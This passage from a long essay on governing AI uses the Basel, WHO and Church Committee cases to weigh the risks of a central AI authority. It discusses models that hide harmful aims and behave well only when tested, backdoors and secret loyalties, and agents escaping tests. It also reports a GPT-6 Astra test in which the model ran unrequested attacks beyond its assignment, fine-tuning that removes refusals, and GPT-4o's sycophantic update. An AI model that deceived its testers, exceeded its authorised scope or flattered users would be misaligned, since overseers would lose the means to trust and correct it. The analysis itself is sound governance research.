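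*The Turner Review* (2009), the UK regulator's report on the crisis, discusses "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". According to StrategicRISK's *The UK's Financial Services Authority has published the Turner review*, the review questioned the belief that mathematical analysis could provide robust measures of trading risk. *FSA criticises overreliance on quantitative models* reports that the review also criticised the models for using short periods of past data, underestimating extreme events and tending to assume that the future would resemble the past. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* names regulator-approved risk measures and credit ratings among the things that had made market prices more influential, and adds that markets become more dangerous when behaviour has a common cause. Goodhart and his fellow signatory Hyun Song Shin helped write it, so it is not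 independent support for their earlier warning.

But the crisis did not directly test Basel II. Wood's *Basel II backlash* notes that officials were already calling for a review before the rules were fully in force. The older value-at-risk approach and the reliance on ratings failed, and Basel II would have extended both. Regulators are also not the only cause of uniformity. Daníelsson and colleagues' 2001 response describes how the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days in October 1998, after banks and hedge funds had all made the same bet without any regulator telling them to.

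In January 2016 the Basel Committee published a standard that replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the cases beyond the cut-off. This answered one of the main criticisms made in 2001, but the change came 15 years later, after a financial crisis.

### The WHO and airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Infection-control experts had long divided respiratory diseases into those that spread through droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and those that spread through tiny floating particles. They put only a few diseases, such as measles and tuberculosis, in the second group. Many textbooks drew the line at five micrometres, although much larger particles can drift across a room.

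The distinction determined what hospitals did. If a disease was airborne, staff needed close-fitting respirators and special isolation rooms, and both were scarce in early 2020. The droplet theory led to public advice about washing hands, cleaning surfaces and keeping a short distance from others, while ventilation got much less attention.

Contrary evidence appeared quickly. On 10 March, before the announcement, 61 people had attended a choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington, one of them with symptoms. Fifty-two of the other 60 became ill, and two people died. Droplets that fall within two metres could hardly explain so many infections. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread. A few days later, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated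 rooms. It gave airborne spread more prominence in April 2021, but did not plainly use the word "airborne" for the virus in its public advice until that December. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said on leaving in 2022 that the WHO should have acted much earlier.

The WHO was right to be uncertain in March 2020, when few people had studied the new virus. It erred by announcing a firm conclusion and then asking for stronger evidence of airborne spread than it had ever had for droplet spread. The droplet theory had also shaped the training and equipment of the specialists who advised the WHO, so accepting that the theory was wrong meant changing those as well as the official advice.

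Much of the pressure for correction came from physicists and engineers who study particles in air and did not depend on the WHO for money or permission. The WHO could advise governments but not overrule them, and Japan was already telling people in March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Millions of infections also gave critics plenty of data. Even with these advantages, the correction took 21 months. A secretive AI authority with the legal power to impose its theory would have fewer outside critics, and it would be trying to prevent the kind of widespread harm that produced the data in this case.

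### AI measures that went out of date

Lawmakers have already written into AI rules the provisional theory that a model's danger rises with the computing power used to train it. This was reasonable in 2023. Larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models, and a regulator can estimate a run's size before it starts. President Biden's order based its reporting threshold on the size of a run, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale, if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

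The link between training compute and capability soon weakened. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses at each step) per token (a short piece of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. By DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as capable as the leading American models of the time. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, six times as many, to train the less capable GPT-4.

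From late 2024 developers also released "reasoning" models, which perform better when they spend more computing power on each answer. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra computing power. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released earlier the same year.

A compute threshold can still help a regulator decide which models to examine first. The EU law also lets the Commission make corrections by changing the threshold, designating a smaller model as a systemic risk or accepting a developer's argument that a larger one is not. But much of the reasoning behind the number no longer holds, and Senator Sanders's bill still uses it.

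SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, went out of date for other reasons. It consists of 500 real software problems, and a program runs tests to check each answer. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 after human developers had screened an older set for faulty problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the problems were in frontier models' training data. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

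Faulty tests make a model look less able than it is, while problems that were in its training data make it look more able. If a regulator used a benchmark like this to measure a dangerous skill, the faulty tests would be the more serious fault, because they could put a dangerous model below the limit. Human screening had not kept out the faulty tests, and 18 months passed between the benchmark's release and the audit. OpenAI could abandon the benchmark with an announcement, but a regulator that had written it into law would have needed new legislation, and companies that had passed would have had reason to oppose the change.

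Developers now also report less confidence that they can learn what a model is up to by reading its written reasoning.

### Would a pause preserve mistakes?

If authorities stopped frontier development, safety researchers would have fewer new models to test their ideas on. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this a main argument against a pause in a 2023 debate among people who mostly agreed that AI was dangerous. She argued that researchers make progress by trying a method, seeing how the model behaves and correcting their mistakes. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well.

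Her evidence was the period before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study and relied mostly on theory. She thought they produced little of use and several misleading ideas that kept confusing the field. She expected the same to happen during a pause, when plausible but false speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody could run the experiments to refute it.

*Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, records several replies, including Daniel Filan's objection that the early theorists had got some things right. A long argument followed over Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the account describes as containing some useful theory and many practical guesses that now look outdated. That is a better record than Belrose allowed, but it still suggests that theorists need experiments to find out which of their guesses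 are wrong.

The pause that most participants had in mind would also have allowed more research than Belrose's argument suggests. It would have banned only new frontier models, so researchers could have gone on studying existing ones, building smaller ones and finding new uses for both. Some supporters wanted to delay the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, though it is possible that nobody would recognise that moment. But Belrose's point about GPT-4 is weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with much more capable models than a pause in 2023 would have.

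Belrose took the good behaviour of language models in experiments as a sign that alignment was going well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes replied that the training behind this behaviour might produce a model that is pleasant to people who have power over it while pursuing other goals. If they are right, researchers could run thousands of successful experiments and grow more confident in a false theory. Others worried that some future systems might deceive their testers, or be too dangerous to run even on a regulator's isolated computer, in which case researchers could not safely discover their mistakes by experiment.

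The value of a pause therefore depends largely on whether weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they do, researchers can find most mistakes on existing models during a pause. If some kinds of failure appear only in stronger models, a pause would delay finding them, but continuing would mean finding them in systems that might be too powerful to stop. Belrose expects progress to be gradual, with each new model only slightly more capable than one researchers already understand, which would avoid this dilemma.

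The debate revived after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, records a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs. Antra called using a pause to work out a safe transition "a pipe dream", arguing that anybody who secretly kept training would gain an enormous advantage, since an AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, is useful even if its owner never reveals it. Antra doubted that people would obey a ban on training for more than three or four years, and thought that treating AI systems as enemies might make them behave like enemies.

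Antra also expected politics to make a pause almost impossible to lift, which would be a serious problem if the theory behind it was wrong. Industries that AI threatens would lobby to keep the ban, and a politician who ended it would be blamed for any later accident. A third participant in the conversation objected to some common aims of safety research, such as making models defer to people, and feared that more work toward those aims could make things worse. On that view, a pause that gave researchers more time could entrench a mistake about what safety means.

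The supporter replied that governments could set the right incentives if they worked out the details before a crisis, and that small companies could keep developing more specialised AI in the meantime. Still, the supporter came away warier of a pause. The conversation was informal, and antra gave no evidence for the estimate of three or four years. The claim about lifting a pause may also be too strong. *Pause For Thought* expects any pause to be temporary, because better chips and training methods would eventually let people train powerful models on ordinary computers. Enforcement would then fail and the pause would end, even if nobody had corrected the theory behind it.

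### Failures that are rare, hidden or irreversible

The failures that matter most are hard to find by testing. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every million tasks. If testers try 10,000 tasks, there is a 99% chance they will see nothing wrong. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tasks in a row without a failure. If the model performed 50 million tasks a day, it would fail about 50 times a day.

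More tests help only if the model behaves the same way in use. A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. A model without such an aim passes the official test 99% of the time, and a model with one passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the inspector should still put the chance of a hidden aim at 9.6%. Ten independent passes would lower it only to 6.9%, whereas one pass on a test that catches nine in ten models with hidden aims would lower it to about 1%. An authority with a long record of passes may therefore know very little about whether a model has a hidden aim, and it cannot tell how little unless it knows how often its test catches such models.

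Researchers can estimate that with models they have trained to hide a harmful aim. But they have to guess how a real model would hide one. They will probably base the guess on the same theory that produced the test, so the test and the estimate would again share any flaw in that theory.

The Basel Committee and the WHO both corrected themselves after their mistakes had harmed people. An AI authority might not get that chance, because the theft of a dangerous model or the loss of control over one may be irreversible. The authority would have to revise its theory in response to smaller failures, such as the escapes from tests in 2026. If officials blamed all of those escapes on a badly configured network, they would fix the network and keep their theory.

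## Why does power gathered to prevent misuse remain available for misuse?

An authority could have the right theory of safety and still do great harm, because the powers it would need to protect people would also work for other purposes. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Preventing the misuse of AI takes surveillance, enforcement and privileged access to strong AI.
2. These powers serve many ends besides prevention.
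3. The limits on their use are rules, which whoever holds the powers can evade or change.
4. The people who hold the powers, and what they want, change over time.

If all four premises are true, the powers stay available for misuse however good the founders' intentions were. This does not mean that anyone will misuse them, and each premise is truer of some authorities than of others.

The power an authority needs depends on what it has to prevent. If training a dangerous model takes a huge data centre, inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without reading anybody's messages. If people could train one on ordinary computers, the authority would have to watch far more people. Privileged access to strong AI is harder to avoid than broad surveillance, because testers often have to run a model without its safeguards to learn what it can do.

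Some powers are also easier to misuse than others. A meter that records a data centre's computation is of little use to a blackmailer. But officials can order a company to stop a training run as punishment for criticising the government, and a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker. Access to strong general-purpose AI is the most adaptable power because it can help with almost any plan.

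The claim about rules is the easiest to dispute. A legislature can withhold funding, a court can overturn a decision, and staff can refuse to carry out an order. An authority cannot simply rewrite these limits. But they hold only while the people who enforce them have some power of their own, so the claim becomes truer as the authority grows more powerful relative to everyone else.

New leaders can be better or worse than the old ones. If each new director has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the authority's powers, the chance that at least one of ten directors is willing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the risk accumulates for any power that never expires. How much harm a bad director does depends on whether anybody can still remove them.

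### The guardian problem

Political scientists have long studied this difficulty in armies. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) asks how a country can have an army strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what they authorise. A weak army may lose a war, but a strong one may take over the country it is supposed to defend. Looking back in *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) thinks he was right in theory but perhaps not in practice, and stresses the importance of norms.

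Economists see the same problem in the state as a whole. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that markets thrive only where political institutions credibly commit the state to respecting economic and political rights. A promise is credible if officials would lose by breaking it. He gives federalism much of the credit for protecting markets in England and the United States, because it divided power between levels of government. On this reasoning, an AI authority's promise to use its powers only for safety has little credibility unless somebody else can ensure that its officials would lose by breaking it.

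*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a formal model to test whether the problem is as hard to escape as it sounds. In the model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many military resources to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards has to use the army against an outside enemy. The general therefore gains from a coup only if he wins it and then survives the enemy.

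To illustrate the model's formulas, suppose ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth 0.4, and attempting a coup subtracts 0.1 from his payoff. His army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards, which gives a coup an 80% chance of success. If the enemy is only as strong as the guards, he also has an 80% chance of beating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54, so he rebels. If the enemy is four times as strong as his army, he has only a 20% chance of beating it. Loyalty is then worth 0.08 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal.

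McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about a threat, rather than the need to meet it, causes disloyalty. In their model, no coup happens when the ruler knows how strong the enemy is. A strong enemy keeps the general loyal, and if the enemy is weak, the ruler can keep him loyal by giving him fewer resources, sometimes fewer than he needs to do his job well. Coups happen when only the general knows the enemy's strength. A ruler who expects a strong enemy gives him a large army, and he turns it on her if the enemy proves weak. If she expects a weak enemy, she gives him a small army, which stays loyal but may lose if the enemy proves strong.

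An AI authority would resemble the dangerous case, because it would usually know more about threats from AI than the ministers who set its budget. But the reassuring part of the result may not apply to it. The general stays loyal because the enemy might defeat him, whereas a director whose AI was far stronger than anyone else's would have little to fear from enemies.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that armies can also betray a ruler without staging a coup, by refusing to defend the ruler against an uprising. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because these often survive a change of regime. The director of an AI authority could similarly threaten to withhold protection if the authority ran a country's only effective defence against AI-assisted hacking.

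### Why armies obey, and what AI could change

Many democracies have kept powerful armies under civilian control for generations. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) counts more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies. If elected governments can control forces with nuclear weapons, they may be able to control an AI agency too. The record of these democracies is the best objection to the whole argument, because it shows that people can live safely with an institution strong enough to overthrow their government.

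Davidson and colleagues reply that this safety has depended on how many people a ruler needs. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In April 1961, for example, French generals seized power in Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. De Gaulle broadcast an order not to obey them, many conscripts heard it on transistor radios, and the revolt collapsed within a week. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would let a leader act without persuading people to help.

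Refusing orders is a legally uncertain safeguard against misuse. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior US commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that might violate civil liberties. Engineers who wanted military AI to refuse such orders would therefore have no settled rule to copy.

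One of three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify for a coup using AI is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. This could come about without a plot. A head of state who commands the armed forces could reasonably ask for military AI that follows his orders. Engineers might train it to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in a crisis officials might deploy it before anyone had resolved the conflict. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because small forces have carried out coups when others did not intervene. They cite 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981.

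Another risk factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. An executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and years later an army might buy one of the successors. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in response to a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would look for ways to help its master in situations nobody had planned for. By 2025, researchers had trained models to deceive users, but it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover.

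The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power to run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that thinks as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's own computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. A director who kept these copies to himself, perhaps citing security or productivity, could use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. As AI replaced the project's researchers, fewer people would remain to notice what he was doing.

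These risk factors also make one another worse. AI researchers that openly obey a director could build secret loyalty to him into other AI systems. A leader with sole access to the best AI could ask it which military systems would support a coup. A secretly loyal system could give bad advice to everyone except its master, which would amount to exclusive access for him.

Davidson and colleagues think the risk would be significantly higher with a single project, because no outside group would have the technical skill to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the government and army would depend on one supplier. They still see a serious risk with several projects, since executives or officials could misuse their positions in any of them.

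Much of this argument depends on a series of events that may not happen. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would want to seize power. All three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and both kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies have deployed AI widely. AI could also strengthen the old safeguard, because an AI soldier that reliably refused unlawful orders would be harder to bribe or frighten than a human one, though whether it refused would depend on who wrote its instructions.

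Some of the conditions have come closer since the paper appeared in April 2025. The executive in the secret-loyalty example needs AI that can do research, which is less hypothetical than it was. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. The military condition has changed less, and no army is known to have replaced its soldiers with AI on a large scale. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model in use is secretly loyal to anyone.

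### From AI project to world government

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (January 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, possibly without a coup. It reasons that somebody has to decide what the AI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AI and all the systems that the AI went on to build.

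The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that the project soon has systems far more capable than any human. It might then be able to automate nearly all the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

Forethought's argument depends on several conditions. People must be able to make AI pursue the aims they choose. The intelligence explosion must be fast, last long enough and happen mostly inside the project, with little outside help. Nobody knows whether all this would happen. Other governments, which could threaten war or cut off chipmaking equipment, must also fail to intervene in time. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can watch it and take it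 over.

An international project would be harder for one ruler to take over, but it could more easily dominate everyone else. Forethought prefers one to a project run by a single government, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But a coalition would have more military power, might control the whole supply chain for chips and would leave fewer strong countries outside to resist it. Forethought holds its recommendations weakly, and they concern only what this scenario makes more desirable, not what would be best overall.

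### Lasting catastrophe or lasting tyranny?

Some philosophers think the world may need a very powerful guardian anyway. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made nuclear weapons at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used them, and ordinary policing could not have caught them all beforehand. Bostrom suspects that some future invention could be as destructive and as easy to make. He argues that countries might need both effective global governance and the ability to stop almost any individual before they act to survive such an invention.

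Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around the neck. Computers analyse the recordings, and officers intervene if they see somebody preparing a forbidden weapon. He knows that a government could use such a system to oppress people. He presents the vulnerability as one reason for these powers, to be weighed against others, and does not say that governments should build the system now.

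In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worries that a world government could become totalitarian and last. He argues that twentieth-century totalitarian regimes fell because they lost wars or because later leaders lost faith in the system, and that popular uprisings rarely threatened them. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign armies to defeat it, and its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare it with. New technology could help it watch people and keep the same leader alive for longer. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government appearing within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25% if it fell to one.

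In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett, who is not the co-author of the "Off Switch" proposal, raised a similar worry about an indefinite pause. He thought that training a model on the scale that might be needed for human-level AI already cost only about $1 million. Since the price of computation had halved every two to three years, he estimated that even an international ban that raised the cost of chips by 1,000% would cause a delay of only about a decade. Better training methods would shorten the delay. He cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. If that rate held for AI in general while chip prices kept falling, the delay would be about two years.

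Barnett was uncertain, but concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state that suppressed the exchange of research ideas. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think the evidence showed that such a catastrophe was coming. His calculation assumes that progress would continue at its old pace, although a research ban would presumably slow it.

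None of the three offers much direct evidence, and Caplan admits that his percentages are guesses. But all three arguments depend on whether dangerous AI stays expensive to build. If it does, an authority can watch a few large data centres, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone is weak. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, individuals pose a greater danger, and the surveillance system that a tyrant could inherit grows as well.

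### Leaders, insiders and thieves

Leaders can abuse powers gathered to prevent misuse, employees can use them without permission, and outsiders can steal them.

In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated how the FBI, the CIA and other agencies had used their powers. It found that they had spied on many law-abiding Americans, under presidents of both parties. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams from three companies. The FBI had spent more than 25 years looking for communist influence in the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group, although it had concluded in the first year that the group tended to avoid communists. The bureau had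 also tried to discredit Martin Luther King and sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

Most of these programmes began as defences against spies or violence. Tom Charles Huston, a former White House aide who had drafted a plan for more domestic spying, told the committee that officials might start by targeting someone carrying a bomb, move on to someone carrying a picket sign, and end with someone who had a bumper sticker for an opposing candidate. Both leaders and the agencies themselves were responsible for the abuse. Some presidents asked the FBI for information about their critics, and some officials hid what they were doing from their superiors.

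The Church Committee's work also supports the view that democracies can correct such abuse. Congress set up permanent committees to oversee the agencies, and in 1978 it required court orders for much of the national security wiretapping inside the United States. But some of the programmes had run for decades by then. The FBI's campaigns against political groups came to light partly because activists burgled one of its offices in 1971 and sent the files to newspapers. Other disclosures came from government insiders who talked to journalists. If AI systems had done the agencies' work, fewer people would have known enough to expose the abuse.

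An employee can do great damage even if every leader behaves well. In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

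The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence that linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reported that the scientific evidence was consistent with this link but not enough on its own to prove where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case or say whether Ivins was guilty. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his material and his skills from a laboratory that existed to protect people from biological weapons.

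Outsiders can steal an agency's tools without help from a disloyal employee. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA. Within weeks, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. There is no public explanation of how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so an insider may have been involved, but the NSA did not intend the leak or the attack.

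Precautions against insiders and thieves can make abuse by leaders easier. Suppose each person with full access to a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year. If 1,000 people have access, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will misuse it that year. With ten people the chance is about 1%, and there are fewer accounts for a thief to break into. But there are also fewer people who could notice or refuse to help if the director misused it. A security officer and a civil libertarian could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same access list was too long or too short.

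### Who holds the strongest capabilities in 2026?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The version on general release refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to give more users access, with looser safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

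At least one government has used a less restricted version of an AI model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment. That is a good safety reason to keep such a version from the public, but doing so means that a private company and a few organisations it works with have abilities that everyone else lacks. This is a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe.

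The US government's dispute with Anthropic is about who may limit a model's use once the government has it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, after talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

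The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the department considered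 necessary and permitted by its contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The judges delayed the ruling's effect, and Press Rundown reports that Anthropic was considering a further challenge. The California decision against the parallel designation remained in force.

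The department has a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a supplier that can switch off military functions also holds power that could be misused. But built-in restrictions are one of the few ways for AI to refuse orders, as the conscripts in Algiers did. If a model refuses certain tasks, the department can replace it with one that accepts them, provided another supplier is willing. A government that owned the only frontier project could write the restrictions itself, without needing another supplier.

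## How could technical failure and political failure coincide?

In a political failure, the people who oversee an AI system do not serve the public, perhaps because a company has captured them or they want to stay in power. In a technical failure, the system does not do what its overseers intend. A government that owned its AI outright could write bad restrictions into it, or good ones that the AI did not follow.

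A society can often recover from one of these failures if it avoids the other. Honest overseers who find that a model is misaligned can withdraw it, and a model that reliably refuses illegitimate orders can frustrate a corrupt overseer. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that once a developer has released a system with both the aim and the ability to disempower humanity, institutions can no longer restrain it, so honest overseers have to act before then. Refusals are also easy to remove. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, and a little more fine-tuning can undo this. An overseer who controlled the weights could remove the refusals before giving the order.

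### When failures cluster

Suppose an authority has a 10% chance of a technical failure and a 10% chance of a political one. If the two are independent, both happen 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and at least one happens 10% + 10% − 1% = 19% of the time. Now suppose the chance of a political failure is 50% whenever there is a technical one, while the overall chance of each stays at 10%. Both then happen 5% of the time, and at least one happens 15% of the time. The table adds a case in which a technical failure makes a political one less likely. All the numbers are illustrative.

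| Chance of political failure, given a technical one | Both happen | At least one happens | Share of troubled cases with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 19.8% | 1% |
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 19% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 33% |

When technical and political failures tend to happen together, an authority is in trouble less often, because the same number of failures falls on fewer occasions. But in a third of the cases where something fails, both the machine and the institution have failed, so neither can correct the other. If the failures were independent, this would be true of only one case in 19.

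Clustering is worse overall if a double failure does more than twice the harm of a single one. Compared with independence, the 50% case makes single failures 8 percentage points less likely and double failures 4 points more likely. A double failure would do far more than twice the harm if people could recover from one failure but not from two.

Reviewers who use the same methods tend to miss the same flaws, but an AI system and an institution have much less in common. If the system and the institution fail together, either something outside them has damaged both or one has damaged the other.

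### Secrecy and haste

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in April 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He worried that a company would use AI to speed up its own research while outsiders knew little about its newest systems. Only a few safety researchers could notice if such a system was misaligned, and they would be busy, under pressure and unable to ask outside experts for help. The same secrecy would let a handful of executives and officials gain enormous power before legislators, courts or voters knew about it.

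Kokotajlo described a mechanism, but nobody has data on how strong it would be. His argument is strongest against hiding what a model can do, what aims its developers gave it and how they tested it. An authority can publish all of this and still protect the model's weights from theft, so his argument gives no reason to leave them unguarded.

Developers who are racing have a motive to hide their research as well as their model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that a race rewards keeping research ideas from competitors, and that this secrecy conflicts with the openness the public needs to hold developers to account. Haste then adds to both the technical and the political risk. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before they face a stronger one. Legislatures and courts cannot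 speed up to match, so more of the important decisions fall to whoever already runs the project.

A race can also make good technical work useless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems are less capable than the most capable system it knows how to handle. The developer can use evaluations to learn when it is about to exceed that limit, but they help only if it can then stop, an ability Carlsmith calls capability restraint. If an authority could not stop because its government had promised to win a race, it might run excellent tests and still release a dangerous model.

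### Leaders who remove the checks

A political failure can cause a technical one more directly. A director who wants to misuse an authority's AI has to evade or remove the people who would notice. Davidson and colleagues, who fear that a leader could build secret loyalties into AI systems, want auditors to examine the models, their training data and the code that trained them. Auditors looking for accidental misalignment would examine much the same things. If the director dismissed the auditors to hide his tampering, he would also lose the people most likely to find a fault he didn't know about.

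Suppose one model in ten is misaligned after training, and auditors catch four out of five of those. Then 2% of models go into use with a hidden fault if the auditors are in place, and 10% do if they are not. The director's decision to go without auditors has therefore made a technical failure five times as likely, even though the technology is the same.

Dismissing dissenters has a similar effect. Someone who objects to an illegitimate order might also have objected to a rushed release. The remaining staff may then keep quiet about a fault even when the director would want to know.

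Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think some would survive, because one person cannot remove them alone. These include government oversight of a company, which a merged body might lack, and contract terms that the technology itself enforces.

A would-be ruler still has a reason to keep some good engineers, because he needs the AI to obey him. But he would have to choose them for loyalty as well as skill, and he could hardly let them ask outsiders to check their work. His own safety would then depend on a small, closed team, the kind Kokotajlo thought likely to miss misalignment.

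### An AI that helps the wrong people

A technical failure can also cause a political one. Officials who rely on an AI system for briefings cannot check every claim in them. If a fault in training makes the system exaggerate foreign threats, officials may demand emergency powers in good faith and then keep them.

Flattery is a more familiar fault. Models can learn it because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI had not intended this, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The episode is not evidence that flattery changes how anyone governs. But the fault would matter more for a leader who has dismissed his critics than for an ordinary user, because he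 has fewer people to contradict a model that praises his plans.

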